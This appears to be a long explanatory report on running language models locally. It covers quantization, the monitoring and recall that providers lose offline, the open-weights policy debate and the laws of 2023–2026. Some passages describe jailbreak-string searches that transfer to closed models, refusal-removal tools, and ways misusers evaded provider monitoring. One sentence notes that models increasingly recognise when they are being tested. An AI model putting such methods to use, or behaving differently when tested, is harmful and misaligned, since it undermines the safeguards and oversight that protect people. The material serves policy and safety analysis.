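At 6 bits and above, neither model loses noticeable quality. At Q2_K, Llama 3 degrades five times as much as Llama 2. One likely reason is that Meta trained Llama 3 on several times more text, so its weights contain finer detail that rounding destroys, though the two models also differ in other ways. Testing only Llama 2 would have made Q2_K look like a reasonable tradeoff. Kurt's finding that 4-bit files lose little is therefore safer to generalize than the exact point at which quality collapses. His five tests also don't cover long conversations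 or whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

Alibaba gives much the same advice in the documentation for its Qwen models, which lists Q8_0, Q5_K_M and Q4_K_M as common choices for models with 8 billion weights.

### Models trained for 4-bit storage

All of these methods compress a model after training. In 2025 and 2026, some developers began using quantization-aware training, which prepares a model for rounding while it is still being trained. The computer keeps a precise copy of the weights but rounds them each time it runs the model, then adjusts the precise copy to reduce the errors that rounding causes. The final weights therefore still work well after rounding.

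OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 with most of their weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, which GGUF now supports. Each block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale, bringing the total to 4.25 bits per weight. The Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 in a 4-bit integer format. Because the 4-bit version of such a model is the original, it makes little sense to ask how much quality it lost in compression.

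Converting Kimi K2.6 to GGUF takes care because the ordinary Q4_0 method picks its own scales, which may not reproduce the levels used in training. For *Kimi-K2.6-GGUF*, ubergarm patched the method to match Moonshot's integers and produced a 584 GB file at 4.55 bits per weight. Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many groups of weights, or experts, for each token. ubergarm stored the experts, which hold nearly all of the weights, in 4 bits and everything else in 8, then made smaller versions by compressing the experts further.

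| Bits per weight | Size (GB) | Perplexity | Rise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.55 | 584 | 1.84 | |
| 3.85 | 494 | 1.90 | 3 |
| 3.25 | 417 | 1.98 | 7 |
| 2.76 | 353 | 2.22 | 20 |
| 2.26 | 290 | 2.67 | 45 |
| 1.83 | 235 | 3.33 | 80 |

Although Kimi was trained for 4 bits, quantizing it further still makes it worse, and ubergarm labels the smallest version "only for the desperate". At 3.25 bits, though, its perplexity rises by only 7%. In llama.cpp's tests, the i-quant IQ3_XXS, which takes about the same space per weight, raised the perplexity of Llama 3 8B by 20%. The comparison is loose because Kimi is more than a hundred times larger, its baseline is already 4-bit, and ubergarm used newer formats.

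Those newer formats also bring back some of the compatibility problems that GGUF was meant to end. They come from ik_llama.cpp, Kawrakow's separate version of llama.cpp, and ubergarm warns that the standard llama.cpp can run only the largest of the files. A GGUF file records which number format each tensor uses, but a program still needs code to read that format.

A 4-bit original leaves less room for compression than a 16-bit one. Rounding a 16-bit model to about 4.5 bits per weight makes it 3.5 times smaller, but Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, already takes only about 4.5 bits per weight as published, at 1,561 GB. *Kimi-K3 GGUF* (2026) offers a 2.67-bit version, which is still 929 GB. Its author did not own a machine that could run it and relied on other users to test it.

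## What a provider loses when a chat model runs offline

A hosted chatbot relies on things that a GGUF file doesn't include, such as account records, logs and filters. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what developers can do with a model on their own servers: monitor use, limit rates, spot unusual activity, investigate abuse, update safeguards, cut off users and shut the model down. It concludes that they lose all these powers over a downloaded copy. The developer does lose them, but some of the controls survive in a weaker form or pass to someone else.

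### The controls one by one

Accounts let a provider decide who uses its model. The provider can ask for identification, exclude whole countries and ban people who break its rules. llama.cpp has no accounts, so anyone with the model file can use it. Even on hosted models, accounts don't always keep unapproved users out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a reseller that gave more than a dozen unrelated customers access to Claude through one account, and hackers who used a stolen access key for about three weeks.

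A developer can still attach usage rules to the weights, as Meta did with LLaMA, and sue anyone who breaks them. But the developer cannot see a breach on someone's laptop and would have to hear about it from a victim, a journalist or the police.

The provider also loses control over conversation logs. Some local programs keep them, but on the user's own disk, where the user can delete them.

Filters are separate programs that check prompts and answers. Developers can publish one alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running the model can easily turn it off. A filter can still work where the user and the operator are different people. A school running a model on its own server, for instance, can filter its pupils' prompts and the model's answers. Filters on hosted models affect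 what people can get. Anthropic found a researcher planning genetic changes to an H5 bird flu virus who had used only its weakest models, because filters on the stronger ones block such work. An open-weight model offers another way around those filters, if it is capable enough for the work.

A provider can limit how many requests an account makes. On a user's own machine, the only limit is the speed of the hardware, which is quite low for a single laptop. One fraudulent dating service used Claude for about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or nearly two a second, before Anthropic banned its accounts. If the average message was 30 tokens long, that meant generating about 59 tokens a second, not counting reading the conversations. The M2 MacBook Pro that Timbers described in 2023 generated about 16 tokens a second. But a fraudster with more money could buy a server and process many conversations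 at once, as a provider does.

Providers can also change a hosted model without asking its users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Someone with a downloaded model would have avoided the bad update, but would also have kept any faults already in their copy until they replaced it.

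OpenAI could undo that update because it controlled the servers. It cannot do the same to downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, according to Casper and colleagues. That figure doesn't count users, since one person or automated system may download the file many times, but any surviving copy can be duplicated. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* acknowledges that the company cannot add protections or revoke access after release.

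### What monitoring catches

Providers' reports on misuse give some idea of what goes unseen on local models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 networks that the company had disrupted since February 2024, including ones behind scams, hacking and governments' covert influence campaigns.

Anthropic's numbers are much larger. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. The figure is a poor measure of dangerous use because Anthropic does not break it down by reason, and people can lose an account for using Claude from an unsupported country. The company also sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child abuse material. Most came from comparing uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known images, which requires the files to pass through the provider's servers.

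Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) is more informative about serious misuse. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 54 used it to move around inside a network after breaking in. The share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Some of this rise may come from how Anthropic chose the cases, since it included only accounts with enough detail to assess.

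Some misuse can be detected only by looking at many conversations together. A fraudulent dating service that used Claude ran more than 4,700 invented personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026. Its apps advertised the personas as real people, and customers paid to exchange messages with them. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled, so its refusal training did almost nothing to stop the fraud. Anthropic could piece the operation together because the traffic passed through its servers. If the operators had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no AI company could have done so.

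OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case that shows the limits of a provider's monitoring. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Other reports the user submitted for editing mentioned locally run models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI does not establish which model, if any, helped with the plan, so the case does not prove that a local model replaced ChatGPT. But OpenAI seems to have learned of the campaign only because someone involved asked ChatGPT for help with paperwork.

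People who could use a local model do not always choose one. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of users, probably in China, who used ChatGPT through VPNs to produce posts criticising American technology policy. They could have used Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI could not say why they risked using a service that could monitor and ban them.

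### Three separate losses

Descriptions of local models as "unfiltered" or "uncontrolled" tend to combine three changes that have different causes. The provider can no longer monitor the model's use when it runs offline. Whether the model refuses requests depends on the choice of training data. The developer loses recall, the ability to withdraw the model, when people can freely copy the weights. The table shows six arrangements, including a hypothetical locked machine, with different combinations of these losses.

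| Arrangement | Can an outside company monitor use? | Is the model trained to refuse? | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The original GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, 2020 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chat model on a locked offline machine, leased from the developer | No | Yes | Yes |
| gpt-oss on another company's website | Yes | Yes | No |
| gpt-oss on the user's laptop | No | Yes | No |
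| An "uncensored" model on the user's laptop | No | Mostly not | No |

The original GPT-3 was not trained to refuse requests, but OpenAI reviewed the programs that used it and could cut them off. With the leased machine, the developer could not see conversations but could take the model back when the contract ended. Some hosted services already give up some oversight through zero data retention, under which the provider agrees not to store a business customer's exchanges. The provider can still filter requests and close the account, but cannot review old conversations. Anthropic lists abuse of this arrangement as one way researchers at state institutions evaded its controls.

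When someone uses gpt-oss through another company's website, the only control missing is OpenAI's ability to withdraw the model, since the company running the site can still keep logs and ban users. Running gpt-oss on a laptop also ends the monitoring, but the model's refusals remain. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* reports that the models perform about as well as the company's hosted ones on its internal safety tests.

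The losses have different remedies. Nomic AI could have kept the refusals in GPT4All's training data, but it still could not have seen what people did with the model. The losses can also make each other worse, because once the weights are public, other people can train the refusals away and the original developer cannot withdraw the altered copies.

### "Unfiltered" and "uncensored" models in 2023

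The GPT4All developers did discuss misuse. In their November 2023 paper, Anand and colleagues wrote that "unfiltered language models like GPT4All" could let malicious users generate dangerous content, such as instructions for building bioweapons. Against this they set the danger of leaving the technology to a few "increasingly secretive research groups", which they considered much worse. (Their sentence weighing the two actually refers to "the risk of focusing on the benefits" of language models. They presumably meant concentrating the benefits in a few hands.)

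"Unfiltered" could have meant that no filter stood between the user and the model, which was true of every GPT4All model. It could also have meant that the developers had removed refusals from the training data, which was true of some models and probably only partly true of the original.

Anand and colleagues gave no evidence for or against their conclusion. The bioweapons example was far-fetched for their own models, since GPT4All 7B answered only 51% of the easier school science questions correctly. But they did not say how capable a model could be before their conclusion stopped applying, and the risk of misuse depends heavily on a model's capability.

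The paper's table of models in the GPT4All ecosystem includes Wizard 7B Uncensored and Wizard 13B Uncensored. Eric Hartford trained these variants of WizardLM, a LLaMA model tuned on ChatGPT's answers, to refuse as little as possible. The 7B variant averaged 59.8 on the seven reasoning tests, compared with 61.7 for the ordinary version.

In *Uncensored Models*, Hartford gave four reasons for making such models. First, he argued that models trained on ChatGPT's answers inherit what he saw as American and politically liberal values, and that other groups should be able to have models with their own values. Second, he argued that refusals get in the way of legitimate uses, such as writing a novel with evil characters, and that being curious about how a bomb works is neither illegal nor the same as building one. Third, he believed a program on his own computer should do what he wants, as his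 toaster and his car do. Fourth, he argued that people who want to add their own rules need to start from an instruction-tuned model without someone else's.

The first and last of these arguments support letting people choose a model's values, which does not require a model that refuses almost nothing. The second is strongest where a model refuses harmless requests, as the model from the third GPT4All training run did when asked for an ordinary script. The ownership argument settles who decides but does not address harm to other people, which is also why the law restricts knives and cars. Hartford himself thought popular public chatbots were right to resist dangerous questions.

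The argument about concentrated power was still current in May 2026, when the maker of a tool that removes refusals from models told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structures forever" (NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*).

### What users gain

Local models are also attractive for confidential work because no provider receives the data. Doctors record much of what they know about patients as ordinary text, which is hard to search or count. In *Privacy-preserving large language models for structured medical information retrieval*, Wiest, Ferber and colleagues (2024) tested using a local model to extract facts from such text without sending it to a company's servers. They wrote that the EU does not permit the export of personal health data, but EU law allows it under certain conditions. Running the model in the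 hospital avoids the issue because the data stays there.

Researchers used llama.cpp to run three sizes of Llama 2 on 500 patient histories from MIMIC-IV, a set of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. The task was to determine whether each patient had liver cirrhosis, ascites (fluid in the abdomen), abdominal pain, shortness of breath or confusion, and to quote the passage that supported each answer. At first Llama 2 often produced badly formed output that other software could not read. A feature of llama.cpp solved this by allowing only tokens that fit a set grammar. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of three medical experts, who judged the same histories independently and settled their disagreements by discussion.

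| Feature | Cases found by 70B (%) | Flagged cases that were correct, 7B (%) | Flagged cases that were correct, 13B (%) | Flagged cases that were correct, 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver cirrhosis | 100 | 16 | 81 | 56 |
| Ascites | 95 | 16 | 71 | 44 |
| Shortness of breath | 87 | 45 | 86 | 82 |
| Abdominal pain | 84 | 38 | 60 | 86 |
| Confusion | 76 | 34 | 34 | 54 |

For each feature, the 70B model also correctly cleared 94 to 97% of the patients who did not have it. Even with so few errors, false alarms can outnumber real cases when a condition is rare. Only 20 of the 500 patients had ascites. The 70B model found 19 of them and wrongly flagged about 24 other patients, while the 7B model found all 20 and wrongly flagged about 110.

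Wiest and colleagues rate the 70B model best overall, and it was the most accurate on the three symptoms that doctors describe in many ways. On cirrhosis and ascites, which doctors usually name outright, the 13B model raised fewer false alarms, though it missed a quarter of the ascites cases. The 7B model sometimes invented findings, such as confusion in a patient whose history did not mention it. Adding a worked example to the prompt made it report abdominal pain in most patients who had none, and its accuracy on that symptom fell from 71% to 33%.

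A hospital could use the 70B model to pick out records for a person to check, but should not rely on its answers alone. At about 4.8 bits per weight, the model takes up 41 GB and needs a server or a powerful workstation. The version that fits on an ordinary laptop was the least reliable. Wiest and colleagues also noted that in other studies GPT-4 had often done better than Llama 2 at this kind of work, so in 2024 a hospital that ran Llama 2 locally for privacy probably got somewhat less accurate results. They did not test whether a hospital protects its records better than a cloud company would.

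Privacy does not always require an offline model. *Standardized patient profile review using large language models for case adjudication in observational research* describes researchers who could not send patient profiles outside their institution's firewall. They used GPT-4 through a Microsoft cloud service and a version of Llama 2 on a machine rented from Amazon, and called both "locally hosted". The privacy of the profiles depended on those companies' security and promises. A user who runs a model on a disconnected computer can be sure that no text leaves the machine.

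A local model also works without a network and changes only if its owner changes it. Anand and colleagues complained that ChatGPT was unavailable in some places, such as Italy, which had blocked it in 2023. Such a block does not affect a model already on someone's disk. Researchers can rerun an experiment years later on the same weights, whereas a provider may have changed or retired a hosted model by then. A provider also cannot lock people out of a local model by mistake. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 of the bans, more than one in ten.

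The privacy of a local model also depends on the program that runs it. Nomic states that GPT4All keeps all conversations on the user's computer by default, and anyone can check the program's behaviour in its open-source code. Users can choose to contribute their conversations to the GPT4All Data Lake, a collection for training future models. The Data Lake cannot replace a provider's monitoring, because someone using a model to plan a fraud is unlikely to contribute those conversations.

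### The control points that remain

Most people get their models from a hosting site, which can remove a model or restrict who downloads it. Hugging Face seems to use this power sparingly. According to NPR, it listed over 6,000 models that people had altered with one popular method of removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. Taking these models down would make them harder for casual users to find but would not affect existing copies, as Meta discovered when it tried to suppress the LLaMA torrent. The maker of the refusal-removal tool was already working to keep the tool available if the sites took such models down.

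The makers of local chat programs have some influence too, because they choose which models their menus offer. They may also learn what people look for. LM Studio, the company behind another such program, says it processes some information when a user searches for or downloads a model, but does not handle the content of local chats. A user can avoid the menu by loading a GGUF file from elsewhere.

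Fraud, threats and hacking are crimes whichever model someone uses, and police with a warrant can search a computer for saved conversations. Hartford told his users that they were responsible for what they did with a model's output, just as they would be with a knife. But enforcement mostly comes after the harm is done, and only against people the police can identify.

Misuse also tends to involve other companies' services. The fraudulent dating apps needed Apple's and Google's app stores, and Anthropic shared its findings with both. The organisers of the campaign against Takaichi said it lost nearly 200 social media accounts in its first few days. The platforms could remove the accounts without knowing which model, if any, had produced the posts.

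Developers of open-weight models can still gather indirect evidence. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests that they monitor altered versions on public websites, share incident reports, and infer likely misuse from what providers see on comparable hosted models. It acknowledges that none of this makes up for being unable to monitor downloaded copies.

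## The argument over releasing model weights, 2023 to 2026

On 6 June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the LLaMA leak (US Senate, 2023). AI researchers were already arguing about whether companies should let anyone download a model's weights, and with this letter the argument reached Congress. It has mostly been about how much more harm people can do with a released model than they could without it, and how much it matters that nobody can take the model back.

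### The senators' letter and Llama 2

Blumenthal and Hawley objected to how Meta had released LLaMA rather than to openness itself. They accepted that outsiders can find and fix flaws in a model they can download, and that keeping AI inside a few companies could entrench those companies. But they complained that Meta seemed to have released LLaMA without a serious risk assessment, although it should have expected the weights to spread. They asked how many researchers had received the weights, what Meta was doing to track misuse, and whether it had considered offering access through an API instead.

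The senators' main example was a request for a note "pretending to be someone's son asking for money". ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote the note. This is weaker evidence against releasing weights than it looks, because Meta had not trained LLaMA to refuse anything, and a company can publish a model that does refuse. The senators also mentioned that people had already used ChatGPT for phishing and fraud, so its refusals had not stopped them. Their stronger argument was that a company can respond to abuse by updating a hosted model, but not a leaked one.

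Supporters of open-source AI took the letter as a threat. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst quoted in R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, called it a "nasty gram" and an example of the politics of intimidation. The letter did not change Meta's course. Zuckerberg soon discussed the company's open-source plans at a staff meeting, according to VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*. In July, Meta released Llama 2 for download and allowed most businesses to use it.

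The new licence still required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. It also barred everyone from using Llama 2's output to train other large language models, much as OpenAI's terms restricted the use of GPT-3.5-turbo's answers. Meta also published chat versions trained to refuse harmful requests, which addressed the senators' example but not their point about updates.

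### The case for caution

A few months later, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models would be too dangerous to release, at least at first. They meant models that match or beat people at a broad range of mental tasks and could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. They thought that open release had done much more good than harm so far and that the models of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme risks, so their argument did not support banning GPT4All.

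The first argument against releasing model weights is that developers cannot take them back, and users may not want a safer version. People have a reason to install a security update for ordinary software because it protects them, but a safety update to a model often protects other people by removing something the model could do. The users who most worry the developer therefore have the least reason to install it.

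The second part of the argument is that people with the weights can remove the safeguards. Seger and colleagues report that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting a single line of code. Removing refusals takes more work because it means changing the weights. Adding a dangerous ability that the model never had is harder still, since it requires suitable training data and more skill.

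Released weights can also help people attack stronger models whose weights are private, even if the released model is too weak to do much damage itself. Researchers used Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 to search automatically for strings of characters that make a model obey a harmful request, and the strings also worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard. Vicuna-7B is a distilled model small enough to run on a laptop.

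Defenders of open source reply that publication helps people fix flaws more than it helps people exploit them. Seger and colleagues accept this for most software, where a patch is usually quick to write, fixes the problem completely and reaches users automatically. They think large AI models are different because developers often don't know why a model misbehaves, and their fixes are partial and spread slowly. They call this conclusion tentative. That caution seems right because the balance depends on the kind of attack. For example, a better spam filter protects everyone who uses the mail service, whichever model wrote the spam.

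They also suggest ways to get the benefits of openness with less risk, such as releasing a model in stages or giving selected researchers deeper access. These approaches work fairly well for outside testing but do much less for a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines, because it needs the weights themselves.

### Measuring marginal risk

In early 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, objected that studies of the danger usually left out the comparison that mattered. A study might show that an open model can explain how a virus spreads, but Wikipedia can too. What counts is the marginal risk, the harm that the open model adds beyond closed models and existing tools. They propose six steps for assessing it:

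1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies and found six incomplete. One was by Seger and colleagues, whose paper did not describe the existing risk of cyberattacks or offer evidence of an increase. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study may still be right. Several of the 25 authors worked at organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but the framework does not always favour openness. Their analysis found little marginal risk in using open models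 to look for software flaws, but considerable marginal risk in using open image models to make sexual pictures of real people without consent.

### A phishing email from a 7B model

The senators' example of a note from a son in trouble is a good test case. Suppose that in 2023 a fraudster with little technical skill has GPT4All on a laptop and wants to email such a note to thousands of parents.

People ran this fraud long before language models, so the existing risk was substantial. The note needs only a few sentences, which a fraudster can write once and reuse. ChatGPT would also have helped someone who left out the word "pretending", since many people have honest reasons to ask their parents for money. As for defences, mail services filter suspicious messages whether a person or a program wrote them, and a parent can phone the son.

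GPT4All lets a fraudster vary the text of each email cheaply, without an account that anyone could ban. At an M2 MacBook Pro's 16 tokens a second, a 150-token email takes about nine seconds, so one laptop could write some 9,000 different emails a day. That could defeat a filter that looks for the same text sent many times. It would also help a fraudster who writes poor English. But a 7B model doesn't help the fraudster find addresses, get the messages past filters that check the sender and the links, or collect the money without being traced.

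So the marginal risk of this email was probably small, but it was not zero, and nobody had measured it well. Kapoor and colleagues examined a 2023 study by Julian Hazell, which found that language models could write convincing personalised phishing emails very cheaply. They gave it no credit on the fourth step because it did not examine whether the emails would get past the protections in mail services and operating systems. The harm is therefore unproven, though those protections may not hold.

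On the fifth step, mail services can respond by relying less on repeated wording and more on how a sender behaves. The main assumption is that writing is a minor part of the fraudster's work. This is true of one short note, but much less true of a fraud that depends on weeks of friendly conversation. In the dating fraud that Anthropic uncovered in 2026, most of the work was keeping up the conversations, and the model did it.

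### Where the argument weakens

Comparing a model with existing tools is most reassuring when the model only supplies information or a short piece of text. A search engine can find a description of a known software flaw, but it cannot search a company's code for an unknown one and write a working attack. If a model can do the whole job, the right comparison is with hiring a skilled person, which most criminals cannot afford.

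Kapoor and colleagues partly anticipated this. Their low estimate for finding software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that stronger models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. In their example, ChatGPT and Llama 2 found the same flaw in a few lines of code. By June 2026 the US government wanted classified tests of models' hacking abilities, so it no longer took the second assumption for granted.

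Comparing each new release only with the models already available can also hide a growing risk, because the baseline moves with each release. Suppose each of ten releases makes an attack 5% more likely to succeed than the one before. No single increase would look alarming, but the attack would end up 63% more likely to succeed than at the start. Also comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date would reveal the trend, and the six steps allow this.

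The choice of baseline also matters when a hosted model already has the same ability. An open release then adds no new ability, but it removes the chance of a ban or a recall. Kapoor and colleagues rightly warn against assuming that a hosted model's safeguards work. A fair comparison considers how those safeguards perform in practice.

A test on release day can also miss later changes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites DeepSeek-R1, which other people can retrain and whose stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if someone gets around its refusals. It also notes that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. It recommends fresh evaluations when circumstances change, and the most intensive testing for any open release that surpasses the best closed models. Such a release has no comparable hosted model whose misuse could serve as a warning.

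Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot determine whether a model should be released, because it does not weigh the benefits or address unforeseen risks. The two papers disagree less than they first appear to. Seger and colleagues had little to object to in the release of a 7B model in 2023. But when a model has abilities that no earlier one had, the lack of evidence of harm is weak reassurance, because nobody has had a chance to collect it.

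### What the US government decided

President Biden ordered a study of the release of model weights in October 2023. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, carried it out and received 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) concluded that the evidence was not enough either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, measure how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, and prepare to restrict access if the risks grew.

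This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024, but the report acknowledges that waiting for evidence is risky. Proof of danger may come only after someone has developed or released a model with the dangerous ability, which is too late if the model is open.

NTIA also used a definition that left out most laptop models. It covered only models with "at least tens of billions of parameters" that could pose a serious security risk. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, such as GPT4All 7B, were part of the baseline of existing technologies for measuring added risk. Quantization does not affect this test, since a 70B model stored in 4 bits still has 70 billion parameters.

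President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That July, the government moved from monitoring open models to promoting them when the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* listed encouraging open-source and open-weight AI among its goals. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that the plan treated American open models as having "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers around the world might build on them. The plan left developers to decide whether to release a model.

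Some oversight returned in 2026 because of models' hacking abilities, though mainly for closed models. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to set a threshold for "covered frontier models" based on those abilities. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. The order also tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including people who run models at home.

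Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The directive showed how much control a government can have over a hosted model, but it could not have cut off a model that people had already downloaded. People who fear misuse will see that as a drawback of open weights, though it may appeal to customers who lost access overnight.

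The voluntary White House review exempts open models, according to three anonymous sources cited in August by Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. They noted that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), relaying American press reports, added that an exempt model might face review later if its abilities improved sharply. The White House had still not published the review framework by mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

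The exemption makes some sense while open models lag, since the government will usually have tested a closed model with similar abilities first. But testing before release matters more for an open model, because the developer can't hold the model back afterward. A review that begins after a jump in ability would come too late. Meanwhile, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers in December to preserve access to open models, citing benefits such as lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

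### What the new laws ask of large developers

The EU, California and New York have all passed binding laws that use the amount of computation in training to decide which models need the most oversight. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each training token. For LLaMA 7B, with 6.7 billion weights and a trillion tokens, this gives

$$6 \times 6.7 \times 10^9 \times 10^{12} \approx 4 \times 10^{22}\ \text{operations}$$

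The table compares that figure with the legal thresholds.

| Category | Threshold (operations) | Multiple of LLaMA 7B's training | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ (guideline) | 2.5 | Can generate language, images or video |
| EU, model with systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 250 | The Commission can also designate smaller models |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 2,500 | Annual revenue over $500 million for the fullest duties |
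| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | 2,500 | Annual revenue over $500 million |

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires developers to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties but not the last two. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that limit the number of users from this exemption, so Llama 2's licence would not have qualified.

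The exemption ends at the systemic-risk threshold. Above it, Article 55 requires every developer, open or closed, to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. An open developer can do the testing before release, but it will find incidents harder to report when it cannot see how people use the model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no exemption for open weights and treats making a model available for copying or modification as deployment. Large developers must publish a safety framework. All developers above the computation threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Weight theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a leak like LLaMA's would not qualify by itself. New York's RAISE Act, which takes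 effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and neither law stops a developer from releasing weights.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state laws of this kind. A December 2025 executive order (Federal Register, 2025) set up a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws. The order names a Colorado law but not SB 53 or the RAISE Act. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

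### Small models, compressed copies and llama.cpp

A model like GPT4All falls well below all of these thresholds. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered distilled models only if they were distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. GPT4All's answers and GPU time together cost about $1,300. Newer small models can cross the lowest EU threshold because developers train them on far more text. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens using roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, which puts it in the EU's general-purpose category but far below the systemic-risk threshold.

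Thresholds like these are easy to apply, but they measure the computation used to train a model rather than its abilities. As distillation improves, small models may gain abilities that once required far more computation and still fall below the thresholds. The EU can partly address this by using its power to designate models below its threshold.

People who alter a model take on the EU's developer duties only if they change it substantially. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computation used to train the original. GPT4All's final training run, eight hours on eight A100s, used at most about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations. A third of the computation used to train LLaMA 7B is about 1.3 × 10²² operations, more than 180 times as much. Someone who only quantizes a model does no training, so a publisher like TheBloke would not become responsible for the original model. SB 53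 likewise applies only to those who used its threshold amount of computation themselves.

llama.cpp is further still from the reach of these laws. It contains no weights, so it is not a model, and without one it cannot generate anything. Even if a court treated it as an AI system, Article 2 of the EU Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they fall under the rules for high-risk uses, banned uses or transparency. A chat program that comes with a model is more clearly a system, and its developer may have to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.

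The EU AI Act's high-risk rules depend on a system's purpose, not the size of its model. They would cover a company that used llama.cpp and a 4-bit model to build software for ranking job applicants, even if the software ran offline on a single laptop. A fraudster using the same model to write emails would have no duties under the Act's rules for models, but fraud law would still apply.

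## Whether compression weakens safety training

Developers usually test a chat model with 16-bit weights, but the copies that people run on laptops usually have about 4 bits per weight and are often made by someone other than the developer. Kurt's finding that 4-bit files lose little ability does not settle whether a copy still refuses the harmful requests that the original refuses. This question arises only for models that a developer has trained to refuse.

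To answer it, researchers give both versions the same N harmful prompts. If only the copy complies with a of them, and only the original complies with b of them, then

$$\text{shift} = \frac{a-b}{N}, \qquad \text{churn} = \frac{a+b}{N}$$

The shift is the change in the share of harmful prompts that the model complies with, so a positive shift means the compressed copy refuses less. Churn counts every prompt on which the two versions differ, in either direction. Churn can be large even when the shift is zero, so mistaking churn for the shift makes compression look more harmful than it is.

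### Why rounding might matter

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured the error from rounding the weights of two small chat models to 4 bits. In a typical table of weights, the error was about 9% as large as the weights themselves. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals with a smaller change to the weights than that.

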